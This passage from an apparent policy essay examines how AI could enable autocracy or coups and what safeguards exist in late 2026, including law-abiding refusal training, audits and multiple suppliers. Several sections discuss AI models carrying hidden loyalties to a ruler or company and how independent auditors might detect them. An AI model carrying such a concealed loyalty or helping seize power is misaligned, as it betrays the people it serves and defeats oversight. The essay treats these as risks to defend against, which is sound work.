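Large-scale automation could weaken all three. Von Knebel thinks the most likely routes to autocracy are rising inequality and armies that need few citizens, and suggests that autocracies which keep paying for public services, as the Gulf states do, might be the most stable. The role of wealth is less clear. A data centre is as hard to move as an oil well, so its owners have reason to fear voters, but those owners can quickly copy an AI model to another country.

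The evidence on war better explains how people won the vote than how they kept it. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has held regular elections since the early 1950s. No comparable evidence exists on work, because every existing democracy still depends on people's work.

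Von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too young to provide much data and that other causes are hard to rule out. The review also focuses on transitions that leaders began or helped along and mostly leaves out revolutions, so it barely covers crowds like those in Seoul and Dhaka, whose influence automated force threatens most directly.

### An overbearing state or an absent one

Bullock and colleagues, like Hammond in his essays, start from Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor and warn of two ways a state could leave it. Better surveillance and obedient AI officials could turn the state into what they call a despotic Leviathan. If companies and private groups gain more from AI than the government does, the state could become an absent Leviathan, too weak to keep order or protect rights.

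Measures against one danger can increase the other. Encryption protects dissidents but also helps armed groups hide. Identity checks make it easier to trace protesters as well as whoever launched a drone. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between governments that use AI to monitor people and people who use it to conceal their activities, for example through complicated finances or invented identities.

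They do not say how to tell which danger is greater at a given time, so their argument is of limited use for policy. North and colleagues' theory suggests that one danger could lead to the other. If a state could not keep order, its society would probably accept protection from whichever armed group offered it, and that group would have little reason to open access.

### Could AI help to keep access open?

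Drago and Laine do not think the intelligence curse is inevitable. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and then to spread ownership and control of AI widely before people's work loses its value. They also want governments to fund defences against dangers such as engineered pandemics, because a disaster would give governments a reason to centralise control of AI.

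Their plan needs time, and they may have less than they expected. In April 2025 they calculated that it would be almost seven years before AI systems could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person a month. They assumed that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months on the same measure, which would shorten the wait to about four years.

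Broad ownership of AI companies would give people an income that did not depend on their work, but that ownership might not last. In 1992 Russia's government gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable ones. In 2003 the state jailed the richest of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and it later broke up his oil company. Shares in AI companies would protect people only if courts could enforce shareholders' rights against the ruler.

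Competition among AI developers could reduce their rents, as open registration reduced those of companies in the nineteenth century. Rivals could also check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and a government could replace a supplier that demanded too much. But competition needs firms that can afford to enter, and the few that can train a leading model may prefer to share the market rather than compete.

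AI could also help people watch their rulers. A journalist could have a model read every government contract, and a small court could examine an army's records as thoroughly as a ministry can. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them. Bullock and colleagues point to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. The method for selecting notes is public, and it favours those that people with different political views find useful.

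Citizens who discover an illegal order still need somebody who can stop it, though. Bullock and colleagues also describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on their findings.

### Safeguards and how they work

Forethought proposes several safeguards against AI-enabled coups, and most of them try to put back the people who could once refuse.

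Developers could train systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or build hidden loyalties into other systems. A weapon trained this way would refuse as Colonel Kim did, provided someone had decided in advance whose interpretation of the law it follows. The buyer must also want a weapon that can refuse. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic wrote it for its general models, and a government can buy from another developer.

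Auditors could look for hidden loyalties in an AI model by examining the model, its training data and its training code. Having several auditors helps most if they work independently. If three independent auditors each have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty, at least one will find it 87.5 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same AI system for the check, they may find it only half the time, or never if that system shares the loyalty.

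Governments could also buy military systems from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of them to stage a coup. This seems to conflict with consolidated control of the military, which requires a single organisation. Iran's rival forces show one way to divide control, but such forces may fight each other. A government could instead keep one army and require several people, such as a commander, a minister and a judge, to approve its use inside the country. That extends the division between deciding how to fight and deciding when to fight.

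A rule that people must command weapons works by ensuring that someone can refuse to attack. It gives little protection if one loyal officer approves a thousand attacks an hour, or if the ruler can choose which officer to ask.

### Which safeguards are binding in late 2026?

Few of these safeguards have the force of law.

| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems that refuse unlawful orders | Developers' own policies |
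| Audits for hidden loyalties | Voluntary |
| Several suppliers, with limits on what one person commands | Each government's choice |
| Human command of weapons | National military rules, but no specific treaty |
| White House accord | Voluntary |

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that it is not legally enforceable. Such controls might catch an executive who secretly built a loyalty into his company's models. They would do little against a president, and Trump said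 that he would choose who oversees the accord.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It binds the department's staff but does not require a person to approve every strike, and the department can rewrite it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law specifically requires testing models for hidden loyalties.

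While the appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic stands, American law may discourage companies that want military contracts from selling systems that refuse orders.

Older laws still apply to people who give orders to automated forces. The South Korean court that sentenced Yoon to life in prison would not have needed a law on AI if he had sent drones instead of soldiers. But it tried him only after his plan had failed.

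### Why would powerful people accept limits?

Forethought concedes that a leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. But it argues that some, such as terms of service built into the software, are hard for one person to remove, and that even powerful people have reason to support limits while they don't know who would benefit from a coup.

The two neighbours show when that reasoning works. Suppose one of them will soon get an army that is certain to win, no new rivals can arise, and neither knows who it will be. Victory is worth 170 and defeat nothing, so an even chance of each is worth 85. Peace is worth 100, so both should agree now to limits that would bind the winner. A neighbour who thinks his chance of getting the army first is above 59 percent will refuse. Limits are therefore easiest to agree on before anyone has a clear lead, and a company or government that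 already believes it is ahead has the least reason to accept them.
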